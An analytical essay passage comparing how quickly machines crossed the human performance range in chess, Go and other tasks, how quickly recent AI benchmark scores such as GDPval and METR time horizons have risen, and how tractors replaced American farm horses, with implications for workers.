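The longer figures show that chess champions had decades of warning. Machines were beating club players and masters years before they threatened grandmasters.

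### What kept the line straight?

Chess programs improved at a fairly even rate of about 50 rating points a year, but this took exponential growth in computer speed over decades, as well as better algorithms. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, uses this as an argument against expecting runaway AI, because it suggests that exponential growth in the inputs to AI need not produce exponential growth in its performance.

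Some of Felten's readers objected that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two ratings, but an equivalent system could replace each rating R with 10^(R/400) and make the same predictions from the ratio. On that scale, a program gaining 50 Elo points a year doubles its rating about every two and a half years. Felten replied that Elo is the more natural measure because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Another reader countered that games show only who is better than whom, so any number attached to a player's ability is arbitrary.

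The choice of scale does not affect Jones's chess example, because changing the units does not change the year a machine first beats a grandmaster. But Felten's point about inputs matters to the first premise, that machine ability keeps rising. Progress in chess stayed steady while engineers kept multiplying computing power. If they had added only the same amount of speed each year, progress would have slowed.

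Faster hardware explains perhaps half of the rise, and most of the rest must have come from better software. Regan reported in 2014 that doubling a program's speed had once added about 50 Elo points, though the estimate had since fallen to about 30. If speed doubled every two years, even 50 points per doubling would add only 25 points a year, half of Jones's rate.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested how much the software had improved. He had Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then kept halving the time until he had simulated hardware from decades earlier. The first four of the twelve halvings lowered its rating by only 97 Elo points in total, while the last three lowered it by 813. Extra computing power therefore helped most when the program had very little of it.

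Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006, nine years later. That gap probably overstates how much sooner programmers could have matched Kasparov on a home computer, since they develop modern engines by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern computers.

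In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes software that is simply better from software that is better only because programmers designed it for bigger machines. To separate the two, he proposed running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. In the discussion below his post, Hippke guessed that about 70% of the gain over 25 years came from software and 30% from computing power.

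That split is rough. It attributes 700 points over about eight years to software and 375 to hardware, assuming each doubling of computing power adds 70 points. But Hippke also says computing power grew 400-fold in that time. That is more than eight and a half doublings, or about 600 points, which would make the split close to even. The 700 points for software is probably too high, because it comes from matches between versions of the same program. Hardware and software both contributed a great deal, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact division.

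Felten also expected the line to flatten, since no one can play better than perfectly. If a player makes a mistake on one move in a hundred and each game lasts fifty moves, then by his simplified estimate the player completes half of all games without a mistake. The player draws those games against a perfect opponent and so scores at least 25%, which means the perfect opponent's rating can be at most about 200 points higher. Using Regan's work on error rates, Felten put the ceiling near 3600 and thought programs would reach it within a few years. Stockfish 17's rating of about 3640 suggests that the ceiling is a little higher or that the rating lists are not well aligned. Either way, programs had room to improve to more than 700 points above the best person, so they did not stop at the human level.

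### Teams of people and machines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that players use computers during their games. He and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998, according to Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). For some years, a person with a computer was stronger than a computer alone. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary PCs won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Strong players with laptops did better in the tournament than the chess computer Hydra did by itself.

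This advantage probably ended in the 2010s, though no long series of matches fixes the date. By 2014 the best program was rated almost 450 points above any person, so a player who overruled it would usually have been making a mistake. People could still help by comparing several programs or deciding which positions needed more time. But in top correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, which leaves little chance to show that the person adds anything. If the advantage lasted from 1998 until the mid-2010s, teams were ahead for between one and two decades, which is long enough to matter to someone planning a career.

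Games in which the machine starts with fewer pieces show how much programs have improved since. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 to 1.5 despite giving him small advantages such as an extra pawn. In 2020 Komodo played without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost by five games to one. More recently, developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero specifically to play without a knight, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

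The special training matters because an ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. When it starts far behind, it rates every move as losing and does little to set problems for a fallible human. The results of handicap games therefore depend on both a program's general strength and how well it exploits human mistakes.

### What happened to chess players?

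People kept playing chess and following its champions after Deep Blue's victory. More than twenty years later, a review in the London Review of Books described Magnus Carlsen as a celebrity who was supposed to be making chess cool. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although many of those accounts must be inactive. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford presents chess as a "message of hope" from a field that has lived with superhuman machines for decades.

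The work of professional players did change. Kramnik first used computers to store games, then to catch blunders in his analysis. Later programs took over much of the work of judging positions. The New Atlantis describes how engines refuted many lines of play that people had thought sound, leaving fewer positions in which both sides believed they had a chance. Kramnik values the better understanding of chess that computers brought, but thinks they have left players less room to be creative. People still play chess professionally, though machines now do much of the analysis better than any person can.

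Professional chess players have kept their jobs because spectators and sponsors pay to see two people compete under pressure, and a machine's better moves are no substitute for that. An employer who needs a technical question answered or a parcel moved usually cares about the result, and will accept it from a machine if the quality and price are right. The survival of professional chess is therefore weak evidence that other workers will keep their jobs.

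The chess results are weak evidence that machines will put people out of work quickly. They show how fast a machine can go from losing to people to beating them at one task with clear rules and an undisputed score. The matches did not require anyone to decide whether to replace a human player with a machine, and a grandmaster who lost to Deep Fritz could still play another grandmaster the following week for the same fee.

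## How fast do AI systems pass through the range of human ability?

The range of human ability in chess proved to be wide. But the belief that machines will suddenly overtake people comes in large part from the idea that the range of human intelligence in general is tiny.

### How wide is the human range?

Bostrom's line, which puts the village idiot right beside Witten, follows an older drawing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a long line, and imagined planet-sized computers far to the right. Like Bostrom after him, he argued that human brains are much alike, so the village idiot and Einstein are very close together "in the space of brain designs." When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive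 scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be way off on the right.

How long machines take to get from the village idiot to Einstein depends on how much work engineers must do to get them there, not on how far beyond Einstein machines can eventually go. Yudkowsky's point about anatomy is an argument that engineers need to do very little.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are nearly identical but rejects the inference that AI will therefore pass quickly through the range of human ability. Grace argues that harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people differ partly in how many small faults they carry. Breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it work worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random piece would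 improve it. The small physical difference between a dull person and a brilliant one is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it is to build the brilliant one.

This answers the argument from anatomy, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two sides in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He had found Yudkowsky's view convincing, and in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) he had illustrated the possible speeds of progress with an imaginary IQ scale running from rats to Einstein. Grace's records of game-playing programs then persuaded him that computers usually take decades to pass through the range of human performance, and he looked for reasons why.

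The human range in chess may be wide, even though people's brains are alike, because people are badly built for the game. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, so its owner has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks, and the calculator is extremely slow. If brains evolved for something like swinging through trees, the worst chess players may play about as badly as anyone can, while the best have found a way to use more of the brain's power. But Alexander saw a problem with this explanation in driving. Driving uses the eyesight and coordination that brains evolved for, so the human range should be narrow, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

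Alexander also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average happens to fall within the human range. A self-driving car reacts instantly and never gets lost, but it may fail when it meets ice or a stray animal. He thought this was true but found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often.

Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range is enormous, because people are so far beyond other animals. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that took five years to reach the chimpanzee could, at a steady pace, need decades more to pass Einstein. As rough support, he cites brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The gap between the largest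 and smallest men (450) is almost as large as the gap between the smallest man and the largest chimpanzee (550). Brain volume is a poor guide to ability, as Alexander acknowledges, so the comparison shows only that a wide human range isn't absurd.

A wide range would give people more time, but Alexander also argues that if evolution produced such a large increase in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to make bigger.

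Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, argues that people in this dispute confuse learning with competence. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for hours a day since he was five, and most people have barely played at all, so the huge gap in their ratings is weak evidence of how differently they learn. Barnett thinks that people learn new things at fairly similar rates. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played about a hundred million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000.

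Barnett's distinction between learning ability and competence makes a version of Yudkowsky's claim defensible, since a machine that learned as well as a person might pick up any trade quickly. But employers hire for competence. A machine that has learned only as much as a first-year law student can't replace a lawyer with twenty years' practice until it becomes as competent, even if the two have similar learning abilities. The timing of obsolescence therefore depends on how quickly machines pass through the range of human performance.

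In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he pointed out that this took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is a long time for someone deciding whether to retrain.

### Crossing times outside chess

AI Impacts has collected dates for several other tasks:

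| Task | Starting level | Final level | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | Various | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | Before 1987 to 2017 | Over 30 |
| Backgammon | Weak human players | Better than the best people | Various | About 20 |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned | Strong professional | 1998 to 2018 | About 20 |
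| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Slightly worse than specialists | Level with specialists | 1996 to 2016 | 20 |
| Classifying photographs | Typical untrained person | One trained person | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

The draughts figure comes from AI Impacts (2020), and the backgammon figure from Grace's earlier survey.

Go is the best documented of these after chess, but its early record is poor. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website for the early years, because programs rarely played in human tournaments. She dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. They played only three games, which isn't enough to prove that AlphaGo was better. But by October a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. That would make the new version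 stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version would have won fewer than about 11% of its games against him.

Go programs passed through the top of the human range much faster than the rest of it. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program needed a head start of eleven stones to beat an eleven-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program was known to have beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a great champion, by four games to one. Professionals had decades of notice that programs were improving, but only months between the first sign that a program could beat one of them and Lee's defeat. This is closer to the sudden change that Jones describes than anything in the chess record, and a jump in technique caused part of it.

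The StarCraft figure deserves less trust. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its starting date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Those conversations were about the original 1998 game, but DeepMind's AlphaStar won its five games against a strong professional at the sequel, StarCraft II. How AlphaStar compares with humans also depends on whether programs are allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

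In one medical task, detecting diabetic damage in photographs of the back of the eye, AI programs took twenty years to go from slightly worse than specialists to about as good, which is only a small part of the human range. Specialists on average detect 82% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program detected 88% but cleared only 84%. In 2016 a Google program detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about level with eight specialists. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the time at around ten years, but the dates given for the two programs are twenty years apart.

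The one quick crossing is in image classification, where a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and got between 11% and 26% of the images wrong, with a median of 19%. The 2012 winner of the annual contest, a neural network now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. By 2015 the best program's error rate was 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had studied the categories. So the crossing took three years, from the level of the five volunteers to that of one trained annotator. Nobody does this task for a living, and a real expert might have done much better.

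These tasks are also not a representative sample. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts, found that researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody can say when those programs passed a beginner. Games are over-represented because their scores make performance easy to measure.

Most of the recorded crossings took decades, so Grace's "slow traversal" describes the older record well. She knew of few that took only years, and those were mostly in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. But she also suggested that general AI might cross faster, because doubling the size of a brain might add more ability than doubling a chess program's hardware. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, and doubling a brain would increase its size by about seven standard deviations. That suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence,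 which Grace converts, very roughly, into 300 Elo points, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. The 2,082 points from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's peak would take seven doublings at the brain's rate and between 35 and 69 at the programs' rate. The correlations behind this estimate are problematic, as she says. But if newer systems make better use of extra computing power than chess programs did, the old crossing times overestimate how long newer systems will take.

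### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Recent AI systems have crossed several human reference points much faster than the older programs did, though some of the scores below are already old by the standards of the field:

| Test | Human reference | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal: 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 | 28 out of 42 (2024) | 35 out of 42 (2025) |
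| ForecastBench | Error of 0.081 for the best forecasters | 0.131 (GPT-4) | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | About 13% (GPT-4o) | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelancer's finished project | 2.5% (October 2025) | Under 5% (early 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar video games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best general AI model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% using its standard software (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The same day, the model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Scores therefore rose from almost zero to good or nearly perfect, depending on the software, in less than six months. People can solve every game, though any one person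 may not solve them all. The games don't test specialist knowledge, dealing with other people, or work that continues for weeks.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. They needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six, and people had first translated the problems into a formal language. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 points, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit and with the problems in ordinary language. About one contestant in nine won gold in 2025, and a few solved the sixth problem, which neither AI system did. In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky had put the chance that an AI system would reach gold by 2025 above 16%, and Christiano had put it below 8%. The contest leaves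 out most of what research mathematicians do, such as finding a question worth asking and working on it for a year without knowing whether it has an answer.

AI has progressed more slowly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks people and AI models for the probability of future events and measures their average squared error, so lower scores are better. In its October 2025 results, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released about two years later, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would match them in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, in summer 2025. By then, models had passed the ordinary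 public but were taking years to close the gap between the public and the best forecasters. Professional forecasters also have to decide which questions matter and persuade people to act on the answers.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) comes closer to paid work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took them about seven hours each. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at least as good as the expert's in about 13% of comparisons. The figure was just under half for Claude Opus 4.1 in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

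The models' score rose from 13% to 83% in 22 months. In chess, the same change in score would mean a gain of about 600 Elo points, which would take 12 years at Jones's rate of 50 points a year. The comparison favors the models, because a tie counts as a full success on this test but only half a point in chess. Even so, the result is strong evidence that machines can surpass experienced professionals at a defined task within a couple of years. OpenAI designed the test and reported its own models' later scores, so an independent check would be useful.

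*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found much lower success rates at almost the same time. It collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architecture, video and game design, which had taken them 29 hours on average. Judges asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and the best in early 2026 was still below 5%. These figures predate the strongest models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But they show that in the autumn of 2025 models could match professionals on nearly half of one set of tasks and fail on almost all of another. The index leaves out projects that require working with a client or in a team, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do all of a freelancer's job.

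### Why a solved test is not a crossed profession

The gap between those two results has several causes. In GDPval, the model gets a complete brief with the necessary files and has to produce one piece of work. A freelance project may need dozens of files that fit together, and a client will reject a good animation if its sound is missing. Small failure rates also add up over a project. If a machine does each step of a ten-step job correctly 90% of the time, it will complete the job without a mistake only about 35% of the time, unless it notices and repairs its errors.

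How people choose tests is also a problem. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as engineers solve parts of them. Until a driverless car could stay in its lane, for example, nobody could learn much about how it would deal with fire hoses or police officers directing traffic. Nobody seems to have foreseen that pranksters would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on them. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. After sixteen years of fast progress, driving still looked unsolved because people kept finding more parts to the task. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service in several American cities.

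According to the essay, a new employee could have attempted the tests that AI systems were passing in 2023 in the first five minutes on the job, and none of the tests required long work with false starts and revisions. The restriction to short work has weakened a great deal, since later models can complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. The lack of context is harder to remove, because a test has to give every candidate the same information. This leaves out what an accountant learns from ten years at a family firm, such as which relatives must not see the figures.

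The scores are still useful because they set a real lower limit on what a machine can do. The essay adds that some useful applications don't need general intelligence, so machines can master particular tasks unexpectedly early. But once a model scores 100% on a test, that test can no longer measure progress. Models may surpass members of the profession years after that, or may already have surpassed them at the part of the work that clients pay for.

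### Is progress steady or speeding up?

Two widely used charts of AI progress seem to conflict. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number. The best models' scores on this index have risen in a nearly straight line since 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, curves steeply upward.

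The index works much like an Elo rating, with tests in place of opponents. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results. GPT-4 had 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 had 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra had 167 in September 2026. The units are arbitrary, and nothing guarantees that a step from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. The formula makes them equal by assumption.

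METR times skilled people on each task and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. In METR's later estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, in February 2026. Treating the horizon as a measure of ability leads to odd conclusions, even though minutes are real units. Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

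The two charts largely agree when the time horizon is plotted on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space. The horizon then also forms a nearly straight line, and it rises and falls with the Epoch index. Longer tasks are usually harder, and the time people need seems to multiply as difficulty increases, so steady gains in ability can produce a time horizon that keeps doubling. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that an exponential curve of "intelligence" also requires that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. A machine that is brilliant at one thing and helpless at another may have no single place on that scale.

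An unsuitable scale can make progress seem to slow down as well as explode. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) first described progress in image recognition as slowing, but later carried a correction. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as programs approach that limit. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 followed a roughly straight line, with a jump in 2012.

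The choice of scale also affects how much of the chart the human range fills. Take a chess chart that runs from a beginner's rating of 800 to Stockfish 17's rating of about 3640. In Elo points, the range from the beginner to Carlsen's 2882 fills 73% of the chart, and machines appear to cross it slowly. On the equivalent scale of 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, Stockfish's value is nearly 80 times Carlsen's, and the human range fills only the bottom 1.3%. This second chart matches Yudkowsky's drawing, though it is based on the same games. Machines took 49 years to cross the human range on either chart, so we can judge whether that was quick only from the dates.

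The dates suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch found that its best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and a later estimate gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's doubling time for the time horizon was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but its January table gives 89 days when counting only from 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the time horizon at 80% success.

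The same distortion may partly explain both organisations' results, though. Test designers produced many new reasoning and coding tests in 2024, just as companies released models trained to reason. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, equal improvements will look larger. METR's collection has a similar break between very short software tasks and longer ones. The index and the horizon are therefore less independent of each other than they first appear. A speed-up in 2024 is likely, but its size is uncertain.

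### How long does one task take to change hands?

METR's figures can also provide a crossing time for a single kind of task, which is what a worker would want to know. Let t be the length of the task in human working time and h the model's 50% horizon. METR's model of success is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

When t equals h, P is 50%. A larger a means that success drops more steeply as tasks get longer.

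METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and for recent models the 50% horizon is roughly 5 to 11 times as long. If r is this ratio, then r^a = 4, because a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. This gives a = ln 4 / ln r.

Going from 10% success to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an increase of 81 times. For a task of fixed length, the horizon must therefore grow by a factor G such that G^a = 81. The number of doublings is

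log2(G) = (ln 81 / ln 4) × log2(r) ≈ 3.17 × log2(r)

With r at 5 this is 7.4 doublings, and with r at 11 it is 11. How many years that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Years at 89 days each | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.4 |

With a doubling time of four months, AI systems go from a 10% success rate to a 90% success rate in about two and a half to just over three and a half years.

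Past results give a rough check for tasks that take a person one hour. With the same two ratios, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes implies a success rate between 8% and 16% in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, was at 50% in February 2025. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, would have been between 81% and 89% in February 2026. Models thus went through almost the whole range in about three years. Chess programs took about 15 years to cover the same range in their results against one grandmaster, and models would take about 12 on the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. The difference from the text tasks comes mostly from the steeper slope on METR's tasks.

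The calculation assumes that the doubling time holds and that the slope stays the same as models improve, although the slope already varies between models, from 5 to 11. It applies to tasks like METR's, which are mainly software work with results a computer can check. METR has repeatedly warned that its figures don't transfer directly to other kinds of work, where instructions are vaguer and other people are involved.

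A 90% success rate also does not mean that a system is better than a person, because people fail at some of these tasks too. METR has put the 50% horizon of its human testers at only about an hour and a half. A system could therefore overtake a typical tester on a task long before it reached 90%, or reach 90% and still be less reliable than a specialist who knows the code.

For longer tasks, the estimate calls for horizons longer than METR can reliably measure. To succeed nine times in ten on a one-hour task, a model needs a horizon of about 13 hours if the ratio is 5 and 45 hours if it is 11. For an eight-hour task, it needs at least 100 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. It also described its June figures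 for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. In March, it had corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals only about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress.

Programmers who mostly do well-defined one-hour tasks have therefore already seen AI pass through nearly the whole range of human ability at their work, in about the time it takes to earn a university degree. Tests cannot yet show how far AI has moved through that range for work that takes a week or a month.

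## How fast were horses replaced, and are workers in the same position?

The history of working horses is more relevant than chess to what employers do when machines become better or cheaper. Machines took over nearly all of the horses' tasks, and most of the horses disappeared, whereas chess players lost to machines at one task and kept their jobs. Jones says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but farm censuses show that the number fell by 60% in those years and took about four decades to fall by nearly 90%.

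### How many horses were there?

*Horses and Mules*, a table in the US Census Bureau's 1959 Census of Agriculture, gives the number of these animals on farms back to 1840. Figures for those kept elsewhere, such as in towns and mines, are less complete. Roberts's *The Horse* reprints a census count of off-farm horses for 1900, which excludes mules. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), a study of how tractors spread through American farming, gives estimates for 1910, 1920 and 1925.

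| Year | On farms (millions) | Change since previous row | Off farms (millions) | All animals (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | – | 2.9 | 24.5 |
| 1910 | 24.0 | +12% | 3.5 | 27.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% | 2.1 | 27.3 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 0.4 (in 1925) | about 19.3 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | – | – |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | – | – |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% | – | – |

Jones's figure is too high even when animals off the farm are included. Even if none of those animals were left in 1950, the total fell by only a little over 60% from 1930. The number on farms fell 70% from 1920 to 1950, and was 88% below its 1920 level by 1959. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports similar falls from the peak, of 70% by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Jones has the size of the fall about right, but it took twice as long as he says.

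The farm decline was also fairly even in absolute terms. Farms lost 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. The percentage losses grew because each decade began with fewer animals.

Horses were replaced much faster off the farm than on it. The number of non-farm horses fell 89% in fifteen years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to an estimated 380,000 in 1925. A delivery horse had essentially one task, pulling a wagon, and a motor lorry could do it. A farm horse ploughed, planted, cultivated, mowed and hauled, and for a long time no single machine could do all of that. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades that horses got, but that figure averages these two quite different histories and is slightly too long for horses off the farm.

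### Canals and steam engines created work for horses

Jones's chart of engine progress shows the efficiency of steam engines, the share of the fuel's energy they turn into useful work. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, puts it at 0.5% for Thomas Newcomen's engines around 1750, 2% for James Watt's in 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. Efficiency therefore rose fortyfold in 150 years, or about 28% a decade, somewhat faster than Jones's round figure of 20% a decade.

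Steam engines did not reduce the number of horses. American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and five times as many in 1900, even as steam power spread across the country. Railways replaced horses for long-distance work but created even more local haulage for them.

Canals made horses more productive. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse towing a boat could move 50 times as much weight as one pulling a cart. When canal building began to expand quickly in England around 1750, some observers expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport increased traffic enormously, and the country's demand for horses held steady or grew. This is the scale effect, in which a cheaper product sells so much more that the demand for workers rises. The effect may not have occurred on every route, since, according to the essay, it is hard to say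 whether the canal routes employed more horses than the roads they replaced.

Horse numbers fell when the internal combustion engine arrived, and nobody could have predicted when that would happen from a chart of steam efficiency. A steam engine that wasted less coal was still far too large to drive between rows of growing corn. The trend that mattered was how well tractors could do a farm horse's work, which nobody could measure until someone had built a tractor.

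That trend was fairly steady too. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri built an index of tractor quality from the prices and features of nearly every model sold. The index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, a rise of 22% a decade or slightly more, which is close to Jones's rate. His premise of steady improvement therefore holds for the machine that replaced the farm horse, but over 35 years rather than two centuries.

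### Why did tractors take so long?

The share of farm pulling power that came from tractors is a better measure of their progress than the number of horses. Olmstead and Rhode's estimates give the following:

| Year | Tractors' share of pulling power | Animal power (million horsepower) | Total power (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% | 21.0 | 23.5 |
| 1930 | 40% | 16.5 | 27.5 |
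| 1940 | 65% | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| 1950 | 88% | 7.7 | 62.6 |
| 1960 | 97% | 3.0 | 89.3 |

Tractors took about 32 years to go from 10% to 90% of total farm power, roughly twice as long as cars took to displace non-farm horses. At first, tractors mostly added to the power farmers already had. Between 1920 and 1940 their share rose from 11% to 65%, yet the power supplied by animals fell by only 35%, because farmers were using much more power in total.

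Many farmers kept both. Olmstead and Rhode took the ownership figures from a sample of census returns:

| What the farm had | 1940 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules but no tractor | 53% | 17% |
| Both | 19% | 20% |
| A tractor but no horses or mules | 4.5% | 38% |
| Neither | 24% | 25% |

In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Farms with neither could hire a neighbour or a contractor to do their ploughing. By 1954, farms had 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), an agricultural news service.

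Early tractors could do only part of a horse's job. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge and modelled on steam ploughs. They could break ground and power stationary equipment, but they were no use for weeding between growing plants. Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson of 1917 was smaller and cheaper. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could cultivate row crops, and it could also power the machinery it pulled. From 1932, rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

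Farm horses lasted as long as they did because machines overtook them at different tasks in different decades. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor manufacturer assured farmers that "Some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. That was fair given the tractors then on sale, but over the next 25 years engineers removed the reasons for keeping horses one at a time.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, ask whether farmers were slow to see the tractor's advantages, as earlier historians had concluded. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour each year, and ignorance, habit and lack of credit don't hold them back. Given the actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduces the spread of tractors. Farmers adopted tractors slowly because the machines were not yet good enough and labour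 was cheap enough for horses to remain worth using.

Wages mattered because horses needed a lot of human work, so higher pay made them more expensive to keep. In 1944, people spent 792 million hours looking after farm horses and mules, or about 63 hours per animal. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. In the model, farms would have had about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and far fewer at every stage if tractor quality had not improved.

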